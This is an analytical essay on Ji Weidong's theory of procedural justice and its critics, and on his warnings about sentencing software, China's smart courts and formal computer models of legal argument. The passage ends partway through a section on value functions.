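# Ji Weidong's theory of procedural justice and decisions made by algorithms

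## The theory of legal procedure and its critics

Ji Weidong (季卫东), born in 1957, is a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who writes on the sociology of law and on legal reform in China. In 1993, while teaching at Kobe University in Japan, he published "The Significance of Legal Procedure" (法律程序的意义) in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China*. The essay argued that Chinese law needed fair procedure most. Procedure here means the ordered steps, roles and rules of speaking by which people reach a binding decision. The essay became his best-known work, and in the 2000s he expanded it into a general theory of law called neo-proceduralism (新程序主义). He has since applied the same ideas to courts that use software and artificial intelligence.

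When a university expels a student for cheating in an examination, substantive justice, or fairness in the result, depends on whether the student cheated and whether expulsion is the right penalty. Procedural justice depends on how the university reached its decision: whether anyone told the student about the charge, listened to the answer, gave reasons, and kept the examiner who made the accusation from also deciding the case. A university can expel a guilty student without a hearing, or an innocent student after a careful one.

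Lawyers call the protections in this example (notice, a hearing, reasons and an impartial decider) due process. Wang Jinyuan (2001), in *论宪法的正当程序原则* ("On the constitutional principle of due process"), traces the idea from Magna Carta to the amendments of the US Constitution. English lawyers, who call it natural justice, treat it as purely procedural. American courts did too until a New York court decided the Wynehamer case in 1856. After that, judges could also consider whether a law's content was acceptable. Wang's requirements for due process include lawful procedure, equal parties and an open process, as well as a reasonable result. Procedure and substance are therefore harder to separate than the expulsion example suggests, and much of the dispute over Ji's theory concerns the line between them.

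### The argument of the 1993 essay

Ji defines legal procedure as the relations through which people make a decision in a fixed order, manner and form. The decision-maker sorts out the points in dispute by known standards, hears each side fairly, and decides in a way the parties can understand or accept. Ji treats arbitrariness (恣意), or decision at the will of whoever holds power, as the opposite of procedure. Lawyers more often pair procedure with substantive law, as the means of enforcing it, and on that view a correct decision needs no further defence. On Ji's view, a decision can be correct and still arbitrary if only the official's own good sense prevented a different one.

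In imperial China, a single magistrate investigated, judged and governed the same people. Ji wants legal procedure to separate the roles of a party who makes a claim, a party who resists it, and a decider with no stake in the outcome. Each can then hold the others to their roles, which prevents the judge from inventing a claim that nobody brought and the stronger party from deciding its own case.

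In *法學家的現實挑戰*, an essay on the political side of Ji's theory, Qin Tiezheng (2003) explains how such an arrangement limits power while keeping choice open. The procedure screens out differences of rank, so all parties enter on formally equal terms. The result may come only from free and equal exchange within the procedure, so nobody can predict it at the start. This gives a weak party a reason to take part, since the other side has not already won.

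As the case goes on, the uncertainty shrinks. A litigant who has admitted a fact cannot freely take the admission back, and a judge who has ruled on a point is bound by the ruling. Ji calls this a cocoon effect (作茧自缚), after the silkworm that spins its own enclosure. He uses it to explain why a procedure binds the people who took part in it, since they have helped to make the result one move at a time. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann had described a similar mechanism in *Legitimation durch Verfahren* (1969). He argued that people join a procedure because the outcome is open, they play the roles it gives them, and a loser who goes on protesting finds few allies. Luhmann was mainly describing how modern institutions absorb protest, whereas Ji recommends the mechanism to reformers.

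Qin sees the recommendation as political. Under an authoritarian structure, a direct challenge to those in power is likely to fail, but a dispute that enters the courts as a legal question may get an answer without a confrontation. Qin also draws attention to Ji's account of reflection, in which parties who argue their case may arrive at legal ideas that fit a changing society better than the statute does, and may revise their own view of the law. Where one official doctrine dominates, people with less power have to keep their views to themselves and hope that someone looks after their interests.

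Ji's companion article on social change and the legal system, *社会变迁与法制* (Ji 1993), helps explain why China in particular should need this. Ji observes that China had been transforming itself for a century without building institutions to match. Reform kept alternating between decentralizing power and recentralizing it, which Ji calls a trap of dynamic equilibrium. The way out was a "legal channel" (法律通道) to connect the choices of individuals with the choices of institutions. A procedure with real participation is an obvious candidate, because it takes in individuals' claims and produces rules that bind officials.

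Other Chinese scholars shared the diagnosis. In *试论民事程序法的意义*, their article on civil procedure, Qi Shujie and Zhang Dongmei (2000) blame procedural instrumentalism, the view that procedural law exists only to put substantive rights into effect. They write that the slogan "weight on substance, little on procedure" had become the mainstream attitude, shaped legislation and court practice, and eventually damaged the authority of law. In *两种价值序列下的程序基本矛盾*, a study of the tensions within legal procedure, Sun Xiaoxia (2002) traces the attitude further back, to a history in which moral concerns counted for more than legal ones and circumstances for more than logic. Sun gives the example of a judge who joins the public in saying that only an execution will calm popular anger, and argues that a judge acting within a procedure ought to ignore that anger.

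### What neo-proceduralism added

The 1993 essay was about how to restrain power, but it includes a passage on automatic sentencing. Over the following decade, Ji combined it with work on legal interpretation, the ethics of the legal profession and democratic lawmaking, and the whole became known as neo-proceduralism. In the epilogue to an enlarged Chinese edition of these essays, Ji says he put the 1993 essay first because of an intuition that procedural justice is the key to institutional innovation in China. He also notes a trend in the courts of turning certain political issues into legal ones, handling those through procedure, and turning some procedural issues into technical ones.

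The larger change concerns disagreement about values. In *重新認識法律意識形態*, a later article on legal ideology, Ji lists the theories people in China use to defend a legal order: natural law and the social contract, cultural tradition or national spirit, a communitarian public philosophy, and historical materialism. These theories conflict over individualism and community, and over rights and utility, and Ji does not think legal reasoning can rank them. He proposes admitting that the principles compete, giving their supporters ample opportunity to communicate and room to choose, and using fair procedure as the institutional basis for integrating them.

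This is close to the political theory of Jürgen Habermas, who holds that citizens should settle compromises and adjust interests through public discussion. Chinese readers knew that theory well by then. *憲政的理念與現實*, a 1998 essay on constitutionalism, presents Habermas's "deliberative politics" as naturally related to parliamentary and constitutional thought. In neo-proceduralism, procedure still restrains officials, but people with incompatible convictions are also supposed to use it to work out rules they can all live under. This second purpose is much harder to achieve, and it drew the most serious criticism.

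### The objections

Some commentators have asked what is new about neo-proceduralism. Little of it is philosophically new. Luhmann's book dates from 1969 and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from 1971, and American legal theorists were defending the independent value of procedure from the 1970s. In his epilogue, Ji claims only to have brought procedural justice into a Chinese context, matched legal procedures to the way people deal with one another in social networks, and shown that institutional design was possible and open to comparison. He thereby concedes most of the point about novelty, but this leaves open whether his argument is right.

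A more damaging complaint is that Ji values procedure only because it is useful. In a 2002 article in the journal *Legal Science*, Zheng Chunyan raised doubts about the 1993 essay and called in the title for a "value perspective" on procedure. If hearings are justified because they restrain officials, lead people to accept judgments and keep reform orderly, a government that could get these results more easily without hearings would have no reason to keep them.

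Sun Xiaoxia sets out the alternative, which comes from two American writers. Robert Summers distinguished in 1974 between a procedure's capacity to produce good results and its "process value", such as respect for dignity and privacy, which it has whatever the result. Michael Bayles turned the distinction into a rule for judging procedures. One should minimise

EC + MC + DC − PB

where EC is the economic cost of mistaken decisions, MC their moral cost, DC the direct cost of running the procedure, and PB the benefits of the process itself, among them fair treatment, participation and a decision the parties can understand. Tossing a coin keeps DC near zero but does badly on everything else. The last term matters most for the dispute with Ji. Suppose a camera has recorded the student copying. A hearing will not make the decision more accurate, so without PB in the sum it is pure waste. With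 PB it may still be worth holding.

Ji's own statements do little to answer the complaint. The aims he names in the epilogue, institutional innovation and a modern legal system, are both benefits outside the procedure. In *在啟蒙傳統中的新憲政論*, a review of the 2005 edition of Ji's book on constitutionalism, Jiang Yuhao finds the same habit across the whole Chinese constitutional movement, which has treated the rule of law as a means and dropped the question of its worth. The objection seems right about how Ji argues, but it need not defeat his theory, because one could also value the separation of roles and the equal chance to speak as forms of respect without changing either.

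The main critic to charge that the theory is centred on the West is Zhu Suli, who publishes as Suli and answered Ji directly in a 1997 article on postmodern thought and Chinese law. Their exchange took place during a wider quarrel among Chinese intellectuals. In his own contribution to that quarrel, *亦論制度的創新、移植以及自組織性*, Ji (1996) reports one critic's fear that the way the Chinese "New Left" was joining local experience to postmodern language would make the country lose its critical attitude to the old system. Ji agreed with the New Left that markets needed limits but doubted that its programme would bring the economic democracy it promised.

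Zhu states his general position most plainly in *二十世纪中国的现代化和法治* (Suli 1998), an essay on modernisation and the rule of law. He argues that Western powers forced China into modernisation with gunboats and the country then took it up to survive, so its course could not repeat Europe's. In his view, law was only part of the problem. He opens by warning that lawmakers who overlook the conditions for informal cooperation may create a world with more law and less order. If so, a court with carefully separated roles might do harm where neighbours and mediators were already settling disputes tolerably well.

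Ji had given part of an answer before Zhu wrote. In the article on social change, Ji advises reformers to think in terms of functional equivalence, meaning that different institutions can do the same job, and to look in existing conditions for openings where something new could be transplanted, grafted or grown. On this approach, China would need a neutral decider but not necessarily an American jury. Comparative law gives Ji some support, because there is no single Western model to copy. Cao Zhixun (2026), in *民事程序正义的中国图景重绘*, a reconsideration of procedural justice in Chinese civil courts, shows that English lawyers derive the principle from natural justice, Americans from two constitutional amendments, and Germans from the post-war idea of a state under law. Cao accepts that the concept began in the West but sees no reason why it should not become a distinctive concept of Chinese law. Zhu's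 empirical worry remains, because reformers can only find out case by case whether a particular new institution works.

A related objection is that Chinese people, however their courts are designed, care about the right outcome and will not respect a procedure that misses it. Sun Li's article on rule by virtue, *德治与法治正当性分析*, describes the tradition behind this view. Rulers made morality uniform and then fused law with it, which may have worked in a clan society under autocratic government. Sun Li thinks this cannot work now, and argues that a rightful process is itself a kind of morality, which belongs to institutions and leaves individuals free to make their own moral choices. Ji discussed the reinterpretation of Chinese tradition at length in a 2001 article on the possibility of the rule of law in China.

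In *司法判决中的正当程序原则*, a study of due process in administrative cases, He Haibo (2009) asked what Chinese judges do when no statute or regulation sets the procedure an agency must follow. He Haibo counted the legal grounds in the administrative judgments of a published case series, analysed more than ten leading cases and interviewed judges. One case was brought by Tian Yong, a student who sued his university after it refused him a diploma over alleged cheating. He Haibo found that over roughly a decade due process won fairly wide acceptance in judicial review and began to become part of Chinese law. Because the series is a selection of cases, it cannot show how often ordinary judges reason this way. But judges would be unlikely to add procedural duties that no legislator had written down if their culture were hostile to procedure.

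Cao is much less positive about civil courts. Procedural justice there remains a superficial, declaratory ideal that gives way whenever it conflicts with a firm rule. Judges still find facts that the parties never argued and still don't disclose their view of the law, faults that another scholar had listed almost twenty years earlier. Assistants and even clerks hold informal talks with the parties so that the court can avoid a formal hearing and its safeguards. Cao attributes part of this to judges' caseloads. That institutional cause would produce similar shortcuts in a country with quite different traditions, so the courts' poor record supports the cultural objection less than it first appears to.

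The most fundamental objection is that procedure cannot supply values. Ji Tao raised it in *Zhejiang Social Sciences* in 2006, in an article whose title describes procedural reason's resistance to value nihilism as futile. A procedure can settle who may speak, in what order and before whom, but not what the participants should want or which arguments should persuade them. If no value has a better foundation than any other, then neither does the value of hearing everyone.

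Ji Weidong's answer, as far as the article on legal ideology gives one, is that conflict between values is the reason to rely on procedure. People who cannot agree on what is good may still agree on how to decide. This works for people who already accept that their opponents deserve a hearing, but not for someone who believes that one tradition holds the truth, since that person loses by entering the competition at all. So the theory needs at least one substantive commitment, to the equal standing of the participants, which procedure cannot supply. Sun Li openly acknowledges this when speaking of an institutional morality, and neo-proceduralism would be more secure if it did the same.

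### Can a fair procedure make an unjust result legitimate?

Ji's claim that participants bind themselves depends on this question, and psychologists have tested part of it in research that Sun Xiaoxia reviews. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found in the 1970s that people in sharp conflict accept that a third party must decide, but want to control the presentation of their case because they think that is fairer. Experiments in France and Germany gave the same result, although judges there direct the proceedings more than in the adversarial trials Americans are used to. The subjects were university students, which weakens the finding, and China was not among the countries studied. Tom Tyler later questioned Chicago residents who had dealt with the police or the courts. Whether they thought the process had been fair best explained their satisfaction with the outcome.

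Researchers disagree about why. People may think that controlling the process gives them some control over the result, or they may want someone in authority to hear their story. Yasuhei Taniguchi, a Japanese scholar of procedure who was Ji's mentor at Kyoto University, argues instead that people outside the events usually cannot know the correct result, so a sound procedure is the only thing the parties can agree on. *Devising Procedures that are Civil to Promote Justice that is Civilized*, an American law review article, adds that most lawsuits set one right against another rather than right against wrong, and that decent process makes the choice between them bearable.

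All of this evidence concerns whether people accept decisions, and it does not show that they ought to. A court skilled at making people feel heard could leave them content with an unjust result. The cocoon effect has the same limit. A litigant who can no longer withdraw an admission may be stuck with the judgment without having any reason to think it right, and few defendants chose to enter the procedure in the first place. The effect also depends on the outcome being open. If the judge decided the case before the hearing began, the hearing was only a performance, and taking part in it does not oblige the loser to accept the result.

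Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedural justice, which Sun Xiaoxia also uses, helps show what remains of Ji's claim. When several people share a cake, equal slices are fair, and making the person who cuts take the last slice is a reliable way to get them. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice, because there is a correct result (convict the guilty and nobody else) but no procedure that always reaches it. Pure procedural justice covers cases such as a fair lottery, where there is no standard for the result apart from the procedure, so any result the procedure produces is just.

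If a university expels an innocent student after a model hearing, the student is in the same position as the defendant at an imperfect trial. The hearing gives the student a reason to appeal the decision rather than ignore it, and gives everyone else a reason to treat it as binding for now. But the hearing does not make the expulsion just, and if a recording later clears the student, the quality of the hearing does not justify ignoring the recording. Chinese civil procedure likewise allows courts to reopen final judgments under a special supervision procedure.

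Ji's argument is stronger where the law leaves a conflict of values unresolved. Cao even says that when a lawful judge, acting independently and by lawful procedure, gives a fully reasoned judgment, that judgment is the right answer to the value question in the case. A criminal case can raise questions of both fact and value. The trial cannot change whether the defendant took the money, but there may be no answer to whether the theft deserves three or four years in prison, within the range the statute allows, until someone with authority to decide has heard both sides and given reasons.

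## What computer sentencing and smart courts showed

Ji first raised automatic sentencing in the 1993 essay, where he joked that if the computer had been invented earlier, China's ancestors might have designed sentencing software themselves. The imperial penal codes matched punishments to offences so closely that a magistrate had almost no choice of sentence. Ji quotes the passage again in *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (2021), an article first published in Chinese in 2018, and applies it to software that Chinese courts had by then adopted.

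The codes were meant to stop magistrates from punishing people at will. Ji finds this aim understandable but the effects terrible, because the codes suppressed choice along with arbitrariness, and he thinks choice is what makes procedure valuable. Suppose a code fixes one punishment for stealing a given sum. The defendant can still deny the theft, but explaining it would not change the sentence, and the judge has no choice of sentence to justify. An arbitrary judge makes the hearing just as useless by ignoring what the parties say. Procedure in Ji's sense requires a judge who could decide either way and must listen before choosing.

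In *Space of Choice and Judicial Discretion in China* (2004), Ji writes that imperial courts applied the law mechanically in serious cases but flexibly in minor ones, so the history is less uniform than the joke suggests. In his example, a Song dynasty dispute over a broken engagement, the magistrate Liu Kezhuang cited the statute, which prescribed sixty strokes for breaking such a promise, but did not apply it. He told the two families at hearing after hearing to settle privately, at one point hinting at prison, until they agreed. Liu had plenty of choice, but he never had to announce a ruling that either family could dispute. Ji wants judges to make their choices openly and defend them with reasons, which neither the mechanical nor the flexible approach achieved.

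### Sentencing software in Zichuan

Chinese work on sentencing software is older than Ji's essay. A national research programme approved a Shanghai project on computer-aided sentencing in 1986. In 1993, the year of Ji's essay, Zhao Tingguang of Wuhan University led the development of a criminal-law expert system, a program that applies rules its designers wrote in advance. More than 100 courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms adopted it. But the system that made news abroad came from the district court of Zichuan, in Zibo, Shandong province.

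Ji dates the sentencing software's introduction to 2006, but Zichuan was using it earlier. According to International Business Times' *Justice at the Click of a Mouse in China*, a Beijing software company had worked with the court since 2003. *刑事政策之量刑思辯*, a Taiwanese article on the system by Liu Yu-Wei and Liou Hann-Rong, puts its first use in March 2004, and Ji's own footnotes cite Chinese press reports from that year. In 2006 the system attracted international attention, and Ji describes courts at all levels in Shandong using such software. According to its developer, Qin Ye, the software had by then helped decide more than 1,500 cases and covered about 100 crimes.

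To build it, the developers sorted some 1,300 decided cases into 11 types of crime, including theft, bribery and robbery. They recorded how each offence had happened and what sentence followed, and turned the results into sentencing standards. A judge then entered the facts of a new case. Liu and Liou give the example of a case that took three minutes, in which a man had wounded someone with a blade and then surrendered to the police. The program returned six months for the injury. When the judge entered the surrender, the program took off 30 per cent, or 1.8 months, which leaves 4.2 months.

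One man may surrender because he is sorry and another because he knows the police are about to arrest him, but both get the same 1.8 months unless the designers have written a separate entry for each reason. Qin said that the software set standard terms for even subtle distinctions between cases, but somebody has to decide in advance which distinctions count. The judge still decides whether the facts amount to a surrender. The system therefore moved much of the discretion into the design of the standards and the entry of the facts, where a defendant is less likely to notice or dispute it.

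The court had serious reasons for wanting the software. Its president, Wang Jiandong, said that judges in poor mountain districts were often badly trained and abused their discretion. Ji adds corruption, wrongful judgments and "yin and yang" verdicts, in which the same judgment had a true and a false version. He thinks the effort to hold such judges to a common professional standard deserves credit. Some Chinese newspapers called the scheme a farce that showed the court's laziness and would not curb corruption, according to a Reuters report excerpted by China Digital Times. Their doubt about corruption was reasonable, since a judge who has taken a bribe can record a surrender in the software that never happened.

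Ji also argues that the software spread easily because it suited the way of thinking behind the old codes. This cultural explanation seems to be the weakest part of his account, because worry about unequal sentences is common in countries without that history. In 1984 it led the US Congress to pass the Sentencing Reform Act, which set up a commission to write federal sentencing guidelines. Ji denies that these guidelines justify mechanised trials. He describes them as closer to a manual for exercising discretion, with openly stated policies and constitutional review by the courts. That distinction is fair, but the judges in Zichuan also kept the formal power to decide. The practical difference between the two systems depends on how easily a judge can depart from the suggested sentence and whether anyone can challenge the standards behind it.

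### The smart courts of Shanghai and Beijing

Sentencing software deals with one decision, while the smart court programme, which the Supreme People's Court launched under that name in 2016, puts all of a court's work on digital systems. Ji traces the programme to the Court's 1999 reform plan, under which computers were to help judges and lawyers obtain and record case materials, let managers follow the progress of trials, and open hearings to public view. Computerised trial management was already under way at the Haidian District Court in Beijing, where rules from 1998 required staff to enter data as each trial went on. Under those rules, the Haidian court checked the quality of the data every quarter and penalised negligent clerks.

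In 2012 the Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate Court launched a case-handling system for judges. Its 35 subsystems were for tasks such as filing cases, holding remote trials and analysing judgments. The Shanghai High Court built a larger network with 133 applications and a telephone service for litigants and lawyers. Much of this is clerical work, and Ji warns against treating "smart court" as another name for trial by AI. At the end of 2016 the Beijing High Court introduced an "Intelligence Judge" system, which soon became known as the robot judge.

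Shanghai also developed a system for criminal cases known as "206". Shuai Yinan (2020) finds in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度* that such tools can standardise the steps of a case and guide and monitor the people handling it, but have trouble with complex, novel and publicly controversial cases. Cui (2017), the president of the Shanghai High Court, was more enthusiastic and presented the technology in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* as part of the modernisation of the city's courts.

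Ji reports that in June 2017 the Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Committee sent more than a dozen experts to Shanghai, Nanjing and Guiyang to look at the reform of judicial institutions. The courts' presentations had shifted from institutions to technology, which worried him. Some local courts had begun to promote software that wrote judgments automatically or corrected judges' errors by comparison with large sets of past cases. Ji's warning is mainly about these two functions.

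### From draft judgment to "algorithmic dictatorship"

Ji's argument begins with workload. The number of cases reaching Chinese courts was growing by more than ten per cent a year, and the law sets time limits for deciding them. Software that drafts judgments can ease this pressure. Officially the draft is only for reference, and the judge must review and correct it. But Ji expects that overloaded judges facing deadlines will eventually rely on it heavily, partly out of ordinary inertia.

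Once that happens, the judge and the company that processes the data in effect decide cases together. Ji observes that courts already outsource much of their information work, and that the law on the organisation of courts had not caught up with the influence of engineers. When a shared decision is bad, it is hard to hold anyone responsible, because the judge can blame the software, and nobody elected, appointed or trained the programmer to judge.

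The parties then have less reason to argue, because a lawyer's speech changes little if the result depends on the software's draft. Ji calls big data and AI a "guillotine" for courtroom debate. He expects appeals to lose their meaning too. He does not explain how, but if the higher court consulted the same software, the appellant would be asking a second judge to look at the same draft. Ji writes that when such reliance becomes commonplace, "algorithmic dictatorship cannot be avoided". The phrase describes a court in which software in effect settles the case and debate no longer matters, even though a human judge signs the judgment.

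Software that learns from past judgments also learns their mistakes and prejudices, and may magnify them. Courts normally correct themselves when a litigant persuades a judge to see an old question differently, and Ji fears that systems built on past decisions will suppress this way of discovering new rights. He has some evidence that the data were poor. In a 2015 survey by the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate Court, about 62 per cent of judges said that staff did not enter case information accurately enough and that the system had no automatic check on key items. Half thought the system required too many items. Ji also mentions courts falsifying data to improve their performance figures.

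These steps lead to a paradox. Supporters of computer sentencing wanted to use science to open a black box, by which Ji means the private and informal way judges used their discretion. He concludes that the algorithm is itself a black box. It still depends on subjective judgments about which cases to learn from and how much each fact should count, but those judgments now look like calculation. This criticism does not apply equally to every system. Zichuan's deduction for surrender was a fixed number that a court could have published, which is more open than a judge's unspoken feeling about the defendant. The paradox fits better where a private company holds the software, or where nobody can trace a result to a particular rule.

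Ji strongly supports software that helps judges search the law and avoid omissions, and he values smart courts for reducing mechanical work. But he objects when a court requires judges to base their decisions on the software's output, or lets it generate judgments automatically. He therefore wants legislation to define who decides a case and what assistants and engineers may do.

Part of his case rests on what AI can do, and this part has held up less well. Ji doubts that even a system capable of deep learning could give fair and convincing judgments where the facts are difficult and human relationships complicated. Yet he opens the same article by announcing that AI will soon surpass human intelligence. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, a comparison of Chinese and common-law courts, point to judges in Shenzhen who now use large language models to help write their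 decisions. However, the argument about reliance does not depend on the software being weak, because a judge has less reason to check a draft that is nearly always competent than a clumsy one.

The bigger gap is that Ji never measures how much judges rely on these systems. He gives no figure for how often they accepted a draft unchanged, in Zichuan or anywhere else. The developer's figure of 1,500 cases shows that the court used the program, but it would include cases in which the judge overruled it. Observing particular courts can establish that such systems exist, what officials hoped to gain from them and what pressures judges face. This makes Ji's sequence plausible. To show that the sequence actually happens, someone would need to record judges' views before they see the draft, compare those views with the final judgments, and check whether the two diverge more as caseloads rise.

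### Supervisors, defence lawyers and the evidence of gains

Later research suggests that the same result can come about in another way. In *被敞视的法官*, a 2024 study of digital monitoring in Chinese courts, Fan Chuanming argues that software has changed the relationship between judges and their supervisors. Supervisors used to approve certain decisions in advance or review files afterwards. Now they can follow a case as it proceeds, on the same platform as the judge. One Shanghai system has 23 warning points for open comparison with set standards, and the Intermediate Court in Taizhou uses 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue alerts.

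Some courts also use similar cases to model the expected judgment. If the judge's draft differs widely from it, the system alerts the court's leaders, who can step in. A judge who stays within the expected range may never notice any supervision. Fan compares this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, which Michel Foucault used as a model of modern power. The supervision matters to judges because their assessments affect promotion, bonuses and discipline. Fan reasons that a judge who wants a good assessment will do best by using less discretion and satisfying the formal standards.

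In Ji's account, judges follow the software because they are tired and short of time. In Fan's, they may follow it because departing from it is risky, so a lighter caseload would not solve the problem. Ji also expects responsibility to blur, although he concedes that a complete electronic record might help somewhat. Fan describes a system that keeps a record of nearly everything a judge does. Under such a system, a judge can be very accountable for departing from the usual result but hardly accountable for following it when it is wrong. This worry seems more precise than Ji's. However, Fan's evidence is mainly official documents and descriptions of systems, which show what supervisors can do but not how often judges give way.

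Defence lawyers get much less from this visibility. Their gains include online services and access to recordings of hearings, and a party who thinks a hearing was improper can ask the court to check the recording. But to contest a proposed sentence, a lawyer needs to know which facts the judge entered, which past cases the software used and how much weight each factor carried. Access to the case file does not provide this information. Lim and Akdemir find that transparency in common-law courts is meant to let the parties contest a decision, whereas in Chinese courts it lets supervisory authorities follow the process. They compare principles and institutions and do not count how many lawyers have requested or received information about how a sentence was calculated. If they are right, a Chinese court could become much more transparent to its supervisors without the defence learning anything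 new about the sentence.

The case for real gains is strongest on speed. Searching statutes and retrieving files by computer must save some time, and Ji accepts that it does. The national figures mostly describe how widely courts have installed the tools. Fan cites official statistics for 2021 showing that about 91 per cent of newly received cases had electronic files. By the end of that year, 3,256 courts had systems that automatically showed judges similar cases, and 3,191 had software to help write reports on them. These figures don't measure how many days a case took before and after, or whether the judge read the similar cases. Even Zichuan's three minutes are hard to interpret, because faster sentencing is a gain only if the court didn't save the time by hearing less from the defendant.

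Consistency is harder still to assess, because people disagree about its purpose. Lim and Akdemir describe Chinese courts as seeking reliability across the whole system through central oversight, while common-law courts seek accuracy in the individual case. By the first standard, a narrower spread of sentences is itself an improvement. Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, an article on sentencing reform, objects that an accurate prediction of the usual sentence need not be a just sentence. Wang also shares Ji's fear that software meant to assist will come to dominate, and proposes repairing the sentencing rules themselves by separating the punishment an offender deserves from the punishment needed to prevent further crime. In a 2019 article on legal argument, Ji grants that AI can produce similar outcomes in similar cases, but warns that argument may become a formality.

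Fan distinguishes the coherence that judges reach by thinking through what the law requires from uniformity produced by supervision, assessment and cost. Two courts might both start giving about four months for a minor wounding followed by surrender, one because its judges compared their reasons and agreed on that sentence, the other because its judges learned that five months sets off an alert. The sentencing statistics would be identical, so to tell the courts apart, a researcher would have to read the judgments and ask the judges what they would have done without the alert.

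## A formal model of legal argument for computers

Software that helps judges without ending the debate between the parties would have to represent the debate as well as its result. Ji took up this problem in "Legal Argument in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (人工智能时代的法律议论), a 2019 article in the Chinese journal *法学研究*. He repeats the warning about algorithmic dictatorship, but devotes most of the article to what lawyers would need to work out before a computer could model an argument. He borrows answers from logic, rhetoric, Japanese research on legal computing and the study of social networks.

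### Deduction and dispute

Ji starts from the nineteenth-century view that legal interpretation is a deduction. The statute supplies one premise (a university must expel a student who cheats), the judge's findings supply another (this student cheated), and the conclusion follows. Programmers can encode such reasoning directly. In 1986, British researchers encoded the British Nationality Act in a program that people could question about citizenship. For legal systems that rely on precedent, Kevin Ashley built HYPO, which looked for past cases that shared features with a new one and compared how strongly those features favoured each side.

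Deduction alone cannot decide a case when a rule supports more than one conclusion. For example, the word "cheats" leaves it unclear whether a student who carried notes into the examination hall but never looked at them has cheated. Ji thinks the judge then has to justify the decision by letting people with opposed views compete to persuade under a fair procedure. He calls this open dispute legal argument (法律议论), and takes its four features from the Japanese legal philosopher Inoue Tatsuo. People argue only for claims that someone disputes, and only to those who disagree. Anyone who disagrees must give reasons, and either side may rely on whatever both accept. A claim stands once nobody has an objection left.

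People may stop objecting because they have run out of money or patience, so meeting that last condition does not show that they agree. Agreement can justify a decision only if the procedure gave each side a real chance to keep objecting.

### The dialogue protocol

Ji proposes to model such disputes with a communication protocol (通信协议), a set of rules about which moves the parties may make and in what form. Each step follows a scheme by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, with a claim, the facts, the grounds that connect the facts to the claim, the proof behind those grounds, and a rebuttal. Another variable represents the argument's strength.

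Suppose the expelled student goes to court. The claim is that the court should cancel the expulsion, and the main fact is that nobody heard the student first. The ground is a rule that universities must hear students before punishing them, and the proof is the regulation or earlier judgment that establishes the rule. The university's rebuttal might be that the student had already confessed in writing.

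Ji takes the sequence of moves from the Pleadings Game, a computer model that Thomas Gordon described in a 1995 book and called a model of procedural justice in the book's subtitle. A party may make or withdraw a claim, concede, deny, or present a rule, an argument or a rebuttal. The university could concede that it held no hearing but deny that the rule covers students who confess. The student could answer with a second rule, that a confession counts only if the student knew the charge, and the two sides could then argue about which rule takes priority. Other rules allocate the opportunities to speak and the burden of proof, which also keeps the dispute from using up the court's time.

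This part of the article is the closest to the 1993 essay. In a purely deductive program, the user can only supply facts, whereas under the protocol a party can also deny that a rule applies. Each concession narrows what remains in dispute, much as in the cocoon effect.

Other researchers were working along the same lines. Wei Bin's survey of the field, *法律论证人工智能研究的非形式逻辑转向* (2022), describes models in which legal conclusions are defeasible, meaning that a new fact or objection can overturn one that was previously sound. Programmers use this property to represent the burden of proof and how it shifts between the parties. Wei also describes argument schemes, which are patterns of reasoning with critical questions for an opponent to ask.

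Feng Mingkun (2025), in *法律人工智能的論證功能與模型建構*, separates three functions of argument: justifying a conclusion, rebutting one, and persuading an audience. In Feng's view, systems based on formal logic perform only justification. Ji's protocol adds rebuttal, but a program that follows it can check only that the university answered the student's rule, so someone still has to decide whether the answer was good.

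### From Fuller's standards to Struck's topics

Judging an answer requires some standard of value. Ji begins with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that a good legal system meets eight standards. Its rules are general, public, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They do not reach back to punish past conduct, and the government follows them itself. Ji treats these standards as a natural law of procedure, with the shared purpose of excluding arbitrariness by legislators, officials and judges. He then names five tests for whether a decision has excluded it:

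- **Rationality**, which one can measure by how completely people agree.
- **Neutrality**, which requires the decider to hear both sides equally and forbids anyone to judge their own case.
- **Objectivity**, which means that the result is repeatable and that different people share the judgment.
- **Consistency**, which Ji divides into uniformity and satisfaction.
- **Fairness**, which centres on equality but allows devices such as splitting a doubtful sum or drawing lots.

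He puts the stability of the legal system, the balance of interests and fitness for purpose under substantive justice instead.

The old penal codes would do surprisingly well on the scheme's five tests. A published code with one punishment for each size of theft is general, public, clear and stable, and any two magistrates who applied it would reach the same sentence. Zichuan's fixed deduction for surrender would do well for the same reasons. Neutrality is the test closest to Ji's complaint about the codes, but a magistrate can hear both sides equally and then impose the only sentence available. The five tests leave out the quality Ji most values in procedure, a decider whose mind the parties can still change, so the protocol has to supply it.

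Because such tests are too abstract to settle a case, Ji adds a catalogue that Gerhard Struck published in Germany in 1971. It lists 64 "topics", which are common starting points for legal arguments. Some are rules, such as "a later law overrides an earlier one" or "a court draws lots for something it cannot divide". Others are single words such as "equality" or "interest". Ji sorts many of them under Fuller's standards. For example, he places the duty to hear the other side under the government's obligation to keep its own rules. He admits the list is untidy and calls it a subjective hypothesis.

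The ban on contradicting one's own earlier conduct shows how lawyers could make the list more exact. A landlord who has accepted late rent for years might sue to evict the tenant over one late payment. Drawing on the Japanese scholar Nakano Teiichiro, Ji compares what the tenant would lose if the court allowed the change of position with what the landlord would lose if it did not. If the tenant's loss is greater, the ban applies. The tenant's case gets stronger the longer the earlier conduct lasted, and a landlord with an improper purpose may lose despite suffering considerable harm. A programmer could encode much of this, and the landlord and tenant could still argue about every comparison.

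### Putting numbers on values

Comparing two values is harder than comparing two losses. Starting in 2006, the Japanese scholar Hirata worked with mathematicians on a "value function" for law, which Ji adopts. Its two variables are the lawyer who makes the judgment and the legal environment. In civil cases, four principles apply to these variables: fairness, impartiality, speed and economy. The evaluator scores each principle by its own criteria and then combines the scores, using an order of priority if there is a conflict. Ji adds that a computer simulating legal judgment should multiply each value by a weight and look for the highest total.

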